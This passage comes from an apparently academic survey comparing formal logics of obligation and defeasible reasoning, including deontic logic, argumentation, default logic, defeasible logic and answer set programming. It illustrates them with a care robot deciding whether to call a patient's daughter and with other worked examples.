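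This approach makes it harder to derive an unconditional obligation from a conditional one. $O(s/c)$ and $c$ do not give $Os$, because in the best world overall the robot says nothing about a call. This is partly an advantage, since a robot that merely intends to call should drop the plan rather than prepare a confession. José Carmo and Andrew Jones therefore let the robot draw the unconditional conclusion only when the call is settled. They also distinguish ideal from actual obligations. Ideally, the robot ought neither to call nor to say that it did, but once the call is settled, its actual obligation is to say that it called.

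The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that the obligations differ only in when they are in force. This is right about the robot but less convincing for rules that don't involve time, such as "there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white".

### Overridden or violated

Ranking worlds works less well for exceptions. Suppose the robot ought not to call the daughter, but ought to call her if it is her birthday. Then the robot calls her in none of the best worlds, but in all of the best worlds where it is her birthday. If it were her birthday in one of the best worlds overall, the robot would have to both call her and not call her in that world. So it is not her birthday in any of the best worlds, which implies that it ought not to be her birthday.

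John Horty, who bases his own account of "ought" on default logic, illustrated this objection with an example from table manners. Diners ought not to eat with their fingers, except when served asparagus, and the logic implies that nobody ought to serve them asparagus. He doubted that anyone could fix this problem within this approach.

Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, offers a repair that depends on separating overriding from violation. One duty overrides another if three conditions hold:

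- The agent cannot fulfil both.
- The overriding duty applies in more specific circumstances.
- The agent could still fulfil the other duty in those circumstances.

The last condition keeps contrary-to-duty obligations from counting as exceptions. In James Forrester's puzzle, people ought not to kill, but if they kill, they ought to do it gently. The duty to kill gently conflicts with the ban on killing and is more specific. Without the last condition, it would override the ban, so the ban would no longer apply to anyone who killed.

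In Parent's semantics, a world violates a duty if the duty's condition is met, its content is false and no overriding duty applies. One world is at least as good as another if the other also violates every duty that it violates. A birthday with a call is therefore as good as an ordinary day without a call, so there is no duty to prevent birthdays.

But if some worlds with a call are as good as any without, it no longer seems true that the robot ought not to call. Parent therefore adds a second ranking, by how normal the worlds are, and a rule that it is normally not the daughter's birthday. $O(q/p)$ is now true if $q$ holds in one of the most normal worlds where $p$ holds, and none of the most normal worlds where $p$ holds and $q$ fails is at least as good as that world. Since it is not her birthday in the most normal worlds, the duty not to call still holds.

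The logic is also non-monotonic. Given only the rule "do not call", the robot can conclude that it ought not to make a call on the daughter's birthday. Adding the birthday exception removes that conclusion but does not change the robot's unrelated duties on that day.

In the original care robot example, neither d2 nor d3 is more specific than the other, so neither overrides the other. Parent's logic then gives the robot both duties without making everything obligatory, but it does not determine what the robot should do. Parent names a priority relation among obligations as the main extension still to be worked out.

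A designer could avoid this by rewriting d2 as "if she has fallen and asked for privacy, call". That duty is more specific than d3 and overrides it. But a robot that calls would then have violated no duty. This seems right for birthdays and asparagus, where the exception is part of the rule. It fits Ross's promise badly, because the person who breaks it still owes the friend something.

### Beliefs and weighted duties

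*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) tolerates conflicts by weakening the logic. Its obligations are mostly about single facts, such as "the robot calls", with no "and" or "or". An obligation and a prohibition of the same act can then both hold without implying anything else. One deontic extension of answer set programming restricts obligations in the same way.

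The restriction also blocks a paradox described by Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross, who wrote about prima facie duties). In standard deontic logic, if someone ought to post a letter, it follows that they ought to post it or burn it.

Each norm gets a weight, and the agent chooses the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight. Suppose d2 has weight 2 and d3 has weight 1. If the robot knows that the patient has fallen, it calls, which violates only d3 and gives a total weight of 1. Unlike with Parent's exceptions, d3 remains in force and the robot has violated it, so it has something to apologize for. This approach also handles Chisholm's puzzle. After the forbidden call, admitting it has a lower total weight than concealing it, whatever the weights, because concealment adds a second violation to the first.

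Norms can also depend on what the agent believes. In the main example, an emergency vehicle comes up behind a self-driving car. The car ought to move right to let it pass (weight 1) but must not if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car cannot tell whether there is one.

| | No cyclist | Cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car chooses the action whose worst case is least bad, so it stays, although moving would be better if the road were clear. Engesser and Ciabattoni rewrite the norms in terms of belief: "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist", and "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist". The norms no longer conflict. If the car's beliefs are true, the best decision given those beliefs is also the best given the facts, and a standard optimization program can find it.

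This lets a designer specify what the robot should do when it is unsure whether the patient has fallen, but only crudely. Under the rule "Call if you believe she has fallen", the robot does not act on an 8% chance that she is on the floor. Under "Call if you cannot rule out a fall", it calls every night that the alarm stays silent, since a patient can fall without setting it off. The designer could let the robot rule out a fall below some probability, but the logic provides no way to choose that probability.

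### The same sentences as arguments

In ASPIC+, a designer can write Chisholm's obligations as defeasible rules. The robot can then construct one argument that it ought not to call and therefore ought not to say that it called, and another that it called and therefore ought to say so. The arguments rebut each other's final conclusions. This conflict doesn't allow arbitrary conclusions to be derived, but without a priority the grounded extension contains neither argument, so it doesn't settle whether the robot ought to say that it called.

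If the designer ranks the rule about owning up higher, the robot accepts that it ought to own up. It still accepts that it ought not to have called, because nothing attacks that part of the first argument. This is the right answer, but if the designer also adds the strict rule that two obligations combine into one, the robot again concludes that it ought to lie.

van Berkel and Strasser (2022), in *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation*, manage without a priority. They require that the robot's obligations be consistent with what has already happened, which gives these arguments:

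- *own up*: It called, so it ought to say so.
- *don't call*: It ought not to call.
- *keep quiet*: It ought not to call, so it ought not to say that it called.
- *too late*: It has called, so the norm against calling no longer applies.

*Too late* undercuts both *don't call* and *keep quiet*, and nothing attacks *too late*. The robot therefore ought to own up, and it can explain why the norm against calling doesn't count against this. It has no duty to lie, because the duty not to call is gone. But the record that the robot did anything wrong is gone too, and recovering it requires asking what the norms required before the call. *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts* (2025), by the same authors, presents a system that treats exceptions, broken duties and dilemmas as separate kinds of conflict and distinguishes ideal from sub-ideal obligations.

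Real dilemmas remain unresolved. In another of their examples, Smith ought to return a colleague's weapon but also ought to prevent the crime the colleague is planning with it. There are two defensible sets of arguments, one for each duty, as there are for the robot when d2 and d3 have no ranking.

van Berkel and Strasser prove that their arguments give the same conclusions as a large class of *input/output logics*. In these logics, a norm is a pair consisting of a condition and a duty, and is neither true nor false. Facts go in, obligations come out, and if the obligations conflict, the logic keeps the largest sets of norms that avoid the conflict. As with Dung's results about other non-monotonic logics, the equivalence means that argumentation has no advantage in the verdicts. It does give the reasons against an obligation as well as those for it, which the sets of norms leave implicit.

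### Deontic logics inside ASPIC+

A designer can also combine the two approaches by using a deontic logic to supply the rules from which ASPIC+ builds arguments. *From Classical to Non-Monotonic Deontic Logic using ASPIC+* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2019) does this with two logics. Anything provable in the weaker logic becomes a strict rule, and anything provable only in the stronger one becomes a defeasible rule.

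Their example concerns permission. People may use their own knives, which normally means they may use them however they like, for instance to cut bread. But murder is forbidden, and one can murder someone with a knife. In the stronger logic, these premises are inconsistent. In the combined system, nothing attacks the argument that one may use the knife to cut bread, but the argument that one may use it for murder conflicts with an argument that one may not.

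The outcome depends on how the arguments are ordered. Dong and colleagues prefer to rank arguments with defeasible steps below the rest. Under this ordering, one stable extension contains the permission to murder with the knife and another contains its denial. Both contain the ban on murder, which strictly implies that murder with a knife is forbidden. In the first extension, the same act is therefore both forbidden and permitted, which the weaker logic does not count as a contradiction. A sceptical reasoner at least never accepts the permission.

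In *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, Yu and Lu (2024) want to help designers of self-driving cars justify their decisions. They attach each norm to a legal principle and rank the principles. If a car can protect its passenger, Roger, or his dog, Pongo, but not both, the two obligations attack each other. Protecting citizens' lives ranks above protecting life in general, which ranks above protecting property, so the car should protect Roger. The system explains the decision by returning the norms it used and the principle behind them.

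They leave out undercutting, arguing that anyone who denies that a norm applies should have to give a stronger norm for the opposite conclusion. This requirement may work in law, but it would not work for the bed sensor, because a sensor fault is not evidence that the patient is safe. Yu and Lu avoid this problem by assuming that the facts are settled before the legal reasoning begins.

A worse problem is that, as printed, their logic cannot represent a broken duty. One of its strict rules goes from "it ought to be that $p$" and "if $p$ then $q$" to "it ought to be that $q$". Suppose the robot ought not to call, but calls. The classical sentence "if it does not call, then $q$" is then true for every $q$, so the rule makes everything obligatory, which is a contradiction. Under the system's conditions for consistency, there is then a strict argument from "it called" to "it had no duty not to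 call", and no norm can defeat a strict argument from accepted facts. Limiting the rule to cases where $q$ follows from $p$ necessarily would fix this. Chisholm's four sentences are a useful test for any such hybrid.

### Proofs and machine checks

Standard deontic logic does not tolerate conflict, which makes it a poor guide for a robot that has to act when its rules conflict, but a good tool for the people who write those rules. Given d2, d3 and the possibility that a patient who wants privacy might fall, a theorem prover can show that the rules are inconsistent, so the designer knows before any patient falls that the case needs a priority. In the same case, ASPIC+ would produce two extensions without flagging an inconsistency.

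*Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) describes checks of this kind. It translates a set of norms into input for Hyper, an existing prover, and tests whether the norms are consistent and whether a further statement is independent of them. The independence test would catch the faulty translations of Chisholm's sentences, where one sentence follows from another. The paper also notes that large collections of norms are often inconsistent, and therefore proposes combining deontic logic with defeasible logic.

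*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework with software for developing and testing normative theories. For Parent's logic, researchers have automated the underlying monotonic logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, but not yet the part that handles exceptions.

Proofs can also support a duty that an argumentation system would have to take as given. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns Kant's test of universal law into a logic with its own rules of proof. In one example, Karli wants money to travel and considers getting it from Jan by falsely promising to repay it. The logic replaces the particular people with variables, which gives the law that everyone who wants money to travel makes somebody a false promise. Under that law, nobody would believe such promises, so they would not bring in any money. Karli's plan would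 defeat itself if everyone followed it, so it is impermissible.

The premises include no rule against lying. But the derivation needs background knowledge about what would happen if everyone made false promises, so a critic who disputes that knowledge can reject the conclusion without finding a fault in the proof.

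## Comparison with default logic and defeasible logic

Default logic and defeasible logic are the closest alternatives to argumentation. Like ASPIC+, they start from rules with exceptions rather than from a definition of "ought", but they don't use a graph of attacks. If they produce the same conclusions for the care robot with a simpler formalism, a designer needs some other reason to prefer argumentation.

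### Defaults and their extensions

Ray Reiter's default logic adds a new kind of inference rule to classical logic. A *default* has the form

$$\frac{B : C}{D}$$

where $B$ is the prerequisite, $C$ the justification and $D$ the conclusion. As Piazza and Sabatini (2025) explain in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, someone who has proved $B$ may conclude $D$, as long as they cannot prove that $C$ is false. In simple defaults, such as "birds fly", the justification is the same as the conclusion: if Tweety is a bird, and nothing shows that she doesn't fly, conclude that she flies.

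The care robot's rules become:

$$
d_1: \frac{\text{alarm} : \text{fallen} \wedge \neg\text{faulty}}{\text{fallen}} \qquad
d_2: \frac{\text{fallen} : \text{call}}{\text{call}} \qquad
d_3: \frac{\text{privacy} : \neg\text{call}}{\neg\text{call}}
$$

Rule u is now part of d1's justification, so the robot cannot use d1 once it knows that the sensor is faulty.

It is not enough to check a justification against the facts, because other defaults may add conclusions that contradict it. Reiter's solution is to guess the final set of conclusions and then check the guess. Let $W$ be the facts and $E$ the guess, and write $Th(S)$ for everything that follows from $S$ in classical logic. Start with $E_0 = W$ and let

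$$E_{i+1} = Th(E_i) \cup \left\{ D : \tfrac{B\,:\,C}{D} \text{ is a default},\ B \in E_i,\ \neg C \notin E \right\}.$$

If the sets $E_0, E_1, \ldots$ together contain exactly what is in $E$, then $E$ is an *extension*.

When the robot knows about the alarm and the request for privacy, there are two extensions. Both contain the fall, but one contains "call" and the other "do not call". This is the Nixon pattern again. *Borhan* (2023), which describes a program for default logic with priorities, includes Nixon among its test cases. If the robot also knows that the sensor is faulty, only the extension without the call remains.

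Some sets of defaults have no extension. Another test case in *Borhan* is a default that lets one conclude that someone is a man if it is consistent that he isn't. A guessed extension that omits this conclusion fails because the default applies and adds it, and one that includes it fails because the default no longer applies and nothing else supports the conclusion. Dung's stable extensions can fail to exist for the same kind of reason.

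### Reasons as ranked defaults

John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) turns this logic into a theory of what reasons are. A fact is a reason for an action if it triggers a default that favours the action. Horty ranks the defaults and asks which sets of them a reasoner can stand by. Given a set $S$ of defaults that the reasoner has adopted, a default is *binding* if:

- it is triggered, meaning that its prerequisite follows from the facts and the conclusions of $S$;
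- it is not conflicted, meaning that the opposite of its conclusion does not follow from them;
- it is not defeated, meaning that no triggered default of higher rank supports the opposite.

A set is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding given that set. With d2 ranked above d3, {d1, d2} is stable after the alarm, but {d1, d3} is not, because the fall triggers d2, which defeats d3. So there is one extension, and the robot ought to call. Horty also allows defaults that exclude other defaults from consideration. Rule u can therefore keep its original form, and once the sensor turns out to be faulty, the robot ought not to call.

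The theory handles all three stages of the example correctly. It also represents the losing reason naturally, since the request for privacy still triggers d3 even when d2 defeats it. But as with ASPIC+, someone has to supply the ranking.

### Defeasible logic

Donald Nute's defeasible logic does not guess. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, lists its five ingredients. Facts, strict rules and defeasible rules are familiar from ASPIC+, and the other two are:

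- *Defeaters*, which can block a conclusion but never support one. That an animal is heavy is a reason to doubt that it flies, but does not show that it can't.
- A *superiority relation*, which ranks rules that have opposite conclusions.

A reasoner can accept a sentence $q$ if it follows from the facts by strict rules alone. Otherwise, three conditions must hold:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule for $q$ applies, because the reasoner has already accepted everything it requires.
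2. The opposite of $q$ does not follow from the facts by strict rules.
3. Every rule for the opposite of $q$, including defeaters, either requires something that the reasoner has shown to be unprovable or ranks below some rule for $q$ that applies.

In the robot example, d1, d2 and d3 are defeasible rules, and u becomes a defeater from "the sensor is faulty" to "she has not fallen". After the alarm, nothing opposes d1, so the robot accepts that she has fallen. Then d2 applies and outranks d3, so the robot ought to call. If the sensor is faulty, the defeater blocks the conclusion that she has fallen, d2 no longer applies, and d3 prevails.

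The defeater is less selective than an undercutter in ASPIC+, because it opposes the conclusion that she has fallen, whatever the evidence for it. If a camera also shows her on the floor, a fault in the bed sensor would still stop the robot from drawing that conclusion. The designer has to rank the camera rule above the defeater to prevent this.

When d2 and d3 are not ranked, default logic gives one extension with "call" and another with "do not call". Defeasible logic gives neither conclusion because each rule blocks the other, which makes it inherently sceptical.

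Defeasible logic is also fast. Maher proves that a program can find all the conclusions in time proportional to the total length of the rules, as long as the rules contain no variables. The method simplifies the rules by deleting conditions it has established and rules whose conditions it has shown to be unprovable. It never lists arguments or extensions, so it stays fast even when a few rules can produce a huge number of arguments. In default logic, by contrast, deciding whether a conclusion belongs to every extension is at least as hard as the hardest problems on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even for very simple defaults.

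The speed of defeasible logic comes with limitations. The logic allows only rules about single facts and their negations, so a designer cannot enter "either she has fallen or the sensor is faulty", as default logic permits. It also does not detect circular rules. From the single rule "if $p$, then $p$", it can prove neither $p$ nor that $p$ is unprovable. A rule with variables can stand for many separate rules, such as 1,000 for a rule about any three people in a household of ten. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) presents a later version of the logic that still takes linear time without variables, but exponential time in general.

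### Teams and doubts

Defeasible logics differ in how they settle conflicts between rules. In one of Maher's examples, a platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which are two reasons to think it is a mammal. It also lays eggs and has a bill, which are two reasons to think it isn't. The monotreme rule outranks the egg rule, and the fur rule outranks the bill rule. Neither rule for "mammal" outranks both opposing rules, but together they outrank both, so the standard logic concludes by *team defeat* that the platypus is a mammal.

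ASPIC+ does not reach that conclusion with the grounded extension. The arguments from fur and eggs are not ranked against each other, so they defeat each other, as do the arguments from monotremes and bills. Every argument therefore has a defeater, and none is in the grounded extension. Team defeat seems better in ethics too. If every objection to calling the daughter is outweighed by some reason to call, it should not matter that different reasons outweigh different objections.

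Another choice is how to handle doubt. In *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, Governatori and Maher (2017) use a criminal case in which two equally reliable pieces of evidence conflict over whether the defendant was responsible. If the defendant was responsible, they are guilty; otherwise the court presumes innocence.

In a logic that *blocks ambiguity*, responsibility counts as unproved, so the rule about guilt does not apply and the defendant is innocent. In a logic that *propagates ambiguity*, the doubt about responsibility carries over, so the logic proves neither guilt nor innocence. Suppose that innocent defendants get compensation, which is otherwise not payable. Blocking ambiguity then gives compensation to someone whose innocence is in real doubt, while propagating it leaves compensation undecided too, so the court cannot close the case.

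Governatori and Maher think both results are unsatisfactory. They let each condition in a rule have its own standard of proof. The rule for compensation can then require innocence to be provable under ambiguity propagation, while compensation itself is decided under ambiguity blocking. The defendant's innocence does not meet the higher standard, so the default rule applies and the defendant gets no compensation.

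The care robot has the same problem if a pressure mat indicates a fall and an equally reliable camera shows the patient standing. With blocking, the fall is unproved, so d2 does not apply, and the robot firmly concludes that it ought not to call, despite a real doubt about the patient's safety. With propagation, it reaches no verdict, as with the grounded extension. *A flexible framework for defeasible logics* suggests that propagation may be preferable when a wrong conclusion has serious consequences, because it produces fewer conclusions. But drawing fewer conclusions is not enough if doing nothing is the serious mistake. Separate standards of proof are a better answer. The robot could make a telephone call if it had a credible reason to suspect a fall, but require stronger proof before letting strangers into the house.

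### Mrs A refuses treatment

Dennis and Perea del Olmo (2021), in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, add an "ought" operator to defeasible logic and test it on a case from nursing ethics. Mrs A is 88 and lives alone. Her haemoglobin has fallen from 12 to 4 in six months, perhaps because of stomach bleeding that would kill her if untreated. The doctors want to examine her, but she refuses.

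In their rules, anaemia normally means stomach bleeding, which normally leads to death, so the doctor ought to treat the patient. A duty to treat creates a duty to examine, and both create a duty to obtain consent. A refusal is a defeater that outranks these duties. But anaemia can also affect the mind, and if the patient is not in her right mind, her refusal doesn't count and the doctor ought to consult the next of kin. A living will, in which a person sets out treatment decisions in advance, overrides the presumption that she is not in her right mind.

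| What the system knows | What the doctor ought to do |
|---|---|
| anaemia | obtain consent, examine, treat, consult the next of kin |
| anaemia, refusal | the same |
| anaemia, refusal, living will | nothing |

The second row is troubling because the rules ignore the refusal of every anaemic patient who has no living will, and include no assessment of whether she can decide. They also oddly treat a living will as evidence that the patient's mind is clear now, when it only shows what she wanted when she wrote it.

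The second row also does not follow from the logic as printed. The refusal is one of the facts, and no defeasible rule can overturn a fact. Dennis and Perea del Olmo rank the rule that discounts her refusal above the defeater, but their proof conditions compare only rules with opposite conclusions, and these two do not have opposite conclusions. Under the printed conditions, the refusal blocks the duty to treat and leaves only the duty to consult the next of kin, which is arguably better advice. To get the published result, a designer could enter "she says no" as the fact and make "she validly refuses" a defeasible conclusion from it.

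The last row has "nothing" rather than a prohibition on treating Mrs A because a defeater never supports a conclusion. With a defeasible rule in place of the defeater, the system would conclude that the doctor ought *not* to treat her.

Dennis and Perea del Olmo like that the logic separates rules from exceptions, which makes the rules easier to read and update. They are less satisfied with how it handles sequences of actions. The system recommends obtaining consent and performing the examination, but it does not specify that consent comes first or make the examination depend on the patient's answer. They could make consent a condition of the duty to examine, but then that duty would no longer be what obliges the doctor to ask.

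The logic also cannot derive means from ends. If a government ought to enable international travel, and vaccine passports would enable it, the logic cannot derive that the government ought to introduce them. Dennis and Perea del Olmo suggest that from "the government ought to bring about $Y$" and "$X$ leads to $Y$", we should be able to infer that it ought to do $X$. As a general rule this is too strong, because it makes every effective means obligatory. For example, the care robot would be obliged to set off the fire alarm if that would get help for the patient. The argument scheme of Atkinson and Bench-Capon allows the same inference but lets critics ask about side effects and better alternatives, which gives argumentation an advantage over defeasible logic here.

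### Whether argumentation differs in substance

Dung showed in 1995 that Reiter's default logic is a special case of his own theory of argumentation. An argument for a conclusion consists of the justifications that the defaults used to derive it rely on. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of those justifications. The stable extensions of the resulting graph correspond exactly to Reiter's extensions. In the robot example, the argument for calling relies on the sensor not being faulty, so the fact that it is faulty attacks the argument.

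Governatori, Maher and colleagues (2004), in *Argumentation semantics for defeasible logic*, did the same for two defeasible logics, one that blocks ambiguity and one that propagates it. They produced the first Dung-style argumentation system that blocks ambiguity. The difference over the mat and the camera is therefore as much between two kinds of argumentation as between argumentation and defeasible logic.

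Maher (2015), in *Relating Concrete Argumentation Formalisms and Abstract Argumentation*, translates in the other direction, turning any of Dung's graphs into defeasible rules. For each argument, a weak rule rejects it, and a stronger rule accepts it if all its attackers are rejected. Many defeasible logics draw the same conclusions from these rules, and the conclusions match the grounded extension. For the robot with the faulty sensor, these logics accept C, reject A and accept B.

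Maher writes that argumentation and defeasible reasoning are "essentially different names for the same thing". The result is slightly weaker than this. The logics agree because the translated rules are simple, with at most one rule for each side and a clear winner, so a disagreement about team defeat, for example, cannot appear.

*Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (2016) stresses that translating default logic into argumentation makes its inferences easier to inspect. The translation also makes Dung's other semantics available to default logic, so a designer can use the grounded extension when no stable extension exists.

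### Corporal O'Reilly's orders

The correspondence is less straightforward when rules have ranks. In a puzzle of Horty's, it is winter and Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three superior officers. The Captain orders that the heating be on in winter. The Major, who outranks the Captain, orders that the window stay closed in winter. The Colonel, who outranks both, orders that the window be open whenever the heating is on.

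Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, compare three ways of applying the orders:

- *Greedy* repeatedly applies the highest-ranking order whose condition already holds, unless it causes a conflict. The Colonel's order does not apply until the heating is on, so O'Reilly starts with the Major's and closes the window. The heating comes next, and by then it is too late for the Colonel's order.
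- *Reduction* guesses the outcome, treats every order that applies in that outcome as unconditional, and checks that following them by rank produces the guess. If the heating is on, the Colonel's order applies and beats the Major's, so only one guess survives.
- *Optimization* goes through the orders by rank and keeps each one that O'Reilly can obey along with those already kept. It keeps the Colonel's and the Major's, and drops the Captain's because turning on the heating would set them against each other.

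| Method | Heating | Window | Matching way to compare arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | on | closed | weakest link |
| Reduction | on | open | last link |
| Optimization | no duty | closed | weakest link, with extra defeats |

Liao and colleagues prove that the matches in the last column hold whenever no two norms have equal rank. So choosing between the last-link and weakest-link principles in ASPIC+ also means choosing between older methods of reasoning with norms.

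The extra defeats for Optimization are peculiar because the argument for closing the window has to defeat the argument for turning on the heating, even though doing both would not be contradictory.

Liao and colleagues do not say which answer is right. Greedy looks worst for a soldier, because O'Reilly disobeys the Colonel when he could have obeyed. Optimization has some appeal, since leaving the heating off disobeys only the Captain. Horty's conditions for a stable set give the same answer as Reduction.

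That appeal disappears when the weakest rule is about evidence. The care robot's rules have the same structure as the puzzle if d2 ranks above d3 and d3 above d1, the ranking that made the last-link and weakest-link principles disagree. Optimization then keeps both duties and drops d1, so the robot avoids a conflict between its duties by not concluding that the patient has fallen. This is wishful thinking, because the robot cannot choose whether the patient has fallen in the way that O'Reilly can choose to leave the heating off.

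Greedy is efficient, whereas Reduction and Optimization can take a long time on large sets of norms. Reduction also sometimes has no answer.

### When ranks tie

Moral rules often have no strict ranking, and then the match between arguments and ranked defaults can fail. *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation* (Pardo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies a logic by Gerhard Brewka that works like Greedy and picks freely among rules of equal rank. A robot in a care home could face a case with the same structure as the paper's central example. It has two weak rules, to help a patient wash and to answer the door, and two stronger ones. If it is helping her wash, it must not answer the door, and if it is answering the door, it must not help her wash.

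In Brewka's logic, the robot picks one task, and a stronger rule immediately excludes the other. Argumentation with the weakest-link principle also has a stable extension containing both tasks. The argument "wash, so don't answer the door" is only as strong as its weak first step, so the equally weak argument for answering the door can defeat it.

Pardo and colleagues prove that no cleverer definition of attack would fix this, if whether one argument attacks another depends only on the rules in those two arguments, and if arguments attack only what they contradict or undercut. The proof uses the same four rules:

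1. Delete "if answering the door, don't wash". Brewka's logic now allows both tasks, because the robot can settle on the door first and add the washing afterwards.
2. For a stable extension to contain both tasks, the argument for the door must attack "wash, so don't answer the door".
3. Delete the other strong rule instead. By the same reasoning, the argument for washing must attack "answer the door, so don't wash".
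4. Restore both rules. The two attacks remain, so both tasks together are stable again, which Brewka's logic forbids.

An attack relation that reproduces this logic therefore has to depend on rules outside the two conflicting arguments. But arguments are useful as explanations largely because people can judge a conflict by looking at the two sides. On this evidence, argumentation differs in substance from some ranked default logics, and the difference arguably favours argumentation, even though Brewka's logic gives the better verdict about the washing and the door.

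### Robot laws and learned reasons

*Defeasible deontic logic* adds obligations and permissions to defeasible logic. Its operator ⊗ directly expresses contrary-to-duty obligations, which take effect when another duty is broken. "Do not call ⊗ apologize" means that the robot ought not to call, and that if it does, it ought to apologize. But if d2 overrides d3, the duty not to call never takes effect, so a robot that rightly calls owes no apology, though Ross would have said it does.

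Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, use this logic to constrain a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is off-limits. A yellow sign obliges the arm to take the cube to a checkpoint. If the arm has obeyed the law so far, the sign turns green and the cube may enter the centre. If the cube is in the centre illegally, the arm must move it out.

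They compared three agents over 400 runs each. The figures for compliance count a run as lawful only if no part of the cube ever crossed into the centre:

| How the agent treats the law | Reached the goal | Stayed out of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| ignores it | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| counts a violation as a cost | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| rejects plans that it predicts will break it | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The reasoning took about 17 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds for planning each action. Most of the remaining violations came from perception, because the arm has to infer the cube's position from camera images and predict where a push will leave it. Compliance with the laws rose from 64.7% to 93% with the true positions, and to 88.7% with a safety margin of four centimetres. The strict agent incurred the duty to leave the centre 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't at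 the centre.

The strict agent's compliance also depended on how the law was interpreted. If the law forbids only the cube's midpoint from resting in the centre cell, compliance is 97.8% instead of 65.5% for the same runs. The logic cannot determine which interpretation is intended.

The experiment shows that defeasible deontic logic is fast enough to guide a robot, but not that the robot needs it, because Waldner and colleagues did not compare the logic with a simpler list of forbidden moves. They also make the arm stop when permissions deadlock, which would be dangerous in a robot that looks after people.

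Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, applies Horty's theory to a simulated agent that learns by trial and error to carry a package across a narrow bridge. The agent can knock people off the bridge by bumping into them, and people who fall into the water will drown unless it rescues them. One default supports a duty not to push someone who is on the bridge, and another supports a duty to rescue someone who is in the water. The agent learns the defaults and their ranking from a judge who corrects its decisions. A separate component blocks actions that would break a prohibition, and another learns how to carry out rescues.

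In first tests, the agent learned to reason from the judge's feedback and acted on the duties it inferred, though the tests also revealed limitations. Dargasz suggests that if the agent ranks rescue first and pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, its action is arguably justifiable. Many people would object that it has endangered one person to save another. Horty's logic cannot resolve this objection, because it applies whatever ranking the judge has taught. The defaults also don't account for how likely the rescue is to succeed, and Dargasz discusses the neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a weakness of the approach.

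Piazza and Sabatini's default deontic logic (December 2025) is a proof system that treats norms as rules of inference and has no "ought" operator. Each line of a proof has two lists, one of statements that must follow from the premises and one of statements that must not. For the norm that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin unless it is night, "it is night" goes on the second list. A reader can then check each step without first working out a whole extension.

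Piazza and Sabatini replace Reiter's extensions with a variant by Witold Łukaszewicz, in which a default applies only if it doesn't undermine the justification of a default already applied. When three defaults each exclude the next in a circle, this variant gives three extensions, while Reiter's definition gives none.

They prove that their system is complete for credulous reasoning, meaning that anything in at least one extension has a proof. They defend this choice by arguing that sceptical reasoning would rule out too many workable obligations. Without a ranking, the care robot would have one proof that it ought to call and another that it ought not to. This would help someone drafting the norms see every obligation they might support, but it would not settle whether the robot should call.

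## Comparison with answer set programming and logics of action

Answer set programming turns the ideas behind default logic into a practical programming language. A program is a list of rules, and a solver finds every set of conclusions that fits them.

### The care robot as a program

The word "not" in a rule means "cannot be shown". A minus sign is ordinary negation, and ":-" means "if". Once the alarm has sounded, the care robot's program is:

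```
alarm.
privacy.
fallen :- alarm, not faulty.
call   :- fallen.
-call  :- privacy, not call.
```

The first two lines are facts. The third combines d1 with u, so she has fallen if the alarm sounded and nothing shows that the sensor is faulty. The last two are d2 and d3.

As in Reiter's default logic, one guesses a set of conclusions and checks it. To do so, one deletes every rule that has a "not" condition on something in the guess, then deletes the "not" conditions from the other rules. If the remaining rules produce exactly the guessed set, it is a *stable model*, also called an answer set. If the guess is that she has fallen and the robot ought to call, the last rule disappears, the third becomes "fallen if alarm", and the rules produce exactly this guess. A guess with "-call" in place of "call" fails, because the fall still leads to "call". If the programmer adds the fact "faulty",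 the only stable model contains "-call".

The ranking of d2 above d3 is implicit in the condition "not call" in the last rule. To make the two duties equal, the programmer adds "not -call" to the fourth rule, which gives two stable models. To reverse the ranking, the programmer then also deletes "not call" from the last rule. In ASPIC+, either change requires altering only the priorities. This difference hardly matters with five rules, but in a large program a new overriding duty may need an exception in every rule that it can override.

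A programmer can avoid this by naming the rules, listing which outranks which, and writing general rules for when one blocks another, but this amounts to building a small argumentation system inside the program.

### A language and its engine

Argumentation and answer set programming are closely related. Dung turned logic programs into argument graphs much as he did default logic, with the "not" conditions in place of the justifications. The graph's stable extensions correspond to the program's stable models. Its grounded extension corresponds to the *well-founded model*, which can leave statements undecided (Wu, Caminada and Gabbay 2009).

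The translation also works in the other direction, since Dung showed that argumentation is a special form of logic programming. Two rules are enough:

```
accepted(X) :- argument(X), not defeated(X).
defeated(X) :- defeats(Y,X), accepted(Y).
```

With the robot's graph added as facts, the stable models of this program are the graph's stable extensions, so researchers often run argumentation systems on answer set solvers, as Baldi and colleagues did with their weighted version. These solvers can also run other defeasible logics. *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer, 2026) uses one for rational closure, which ranks rules by how exceptional the cases they cover are. Its program ran faster than an existing solver written for rational closure. Argumentation therefore serves largely to state a problem, which answer set programming then solves.

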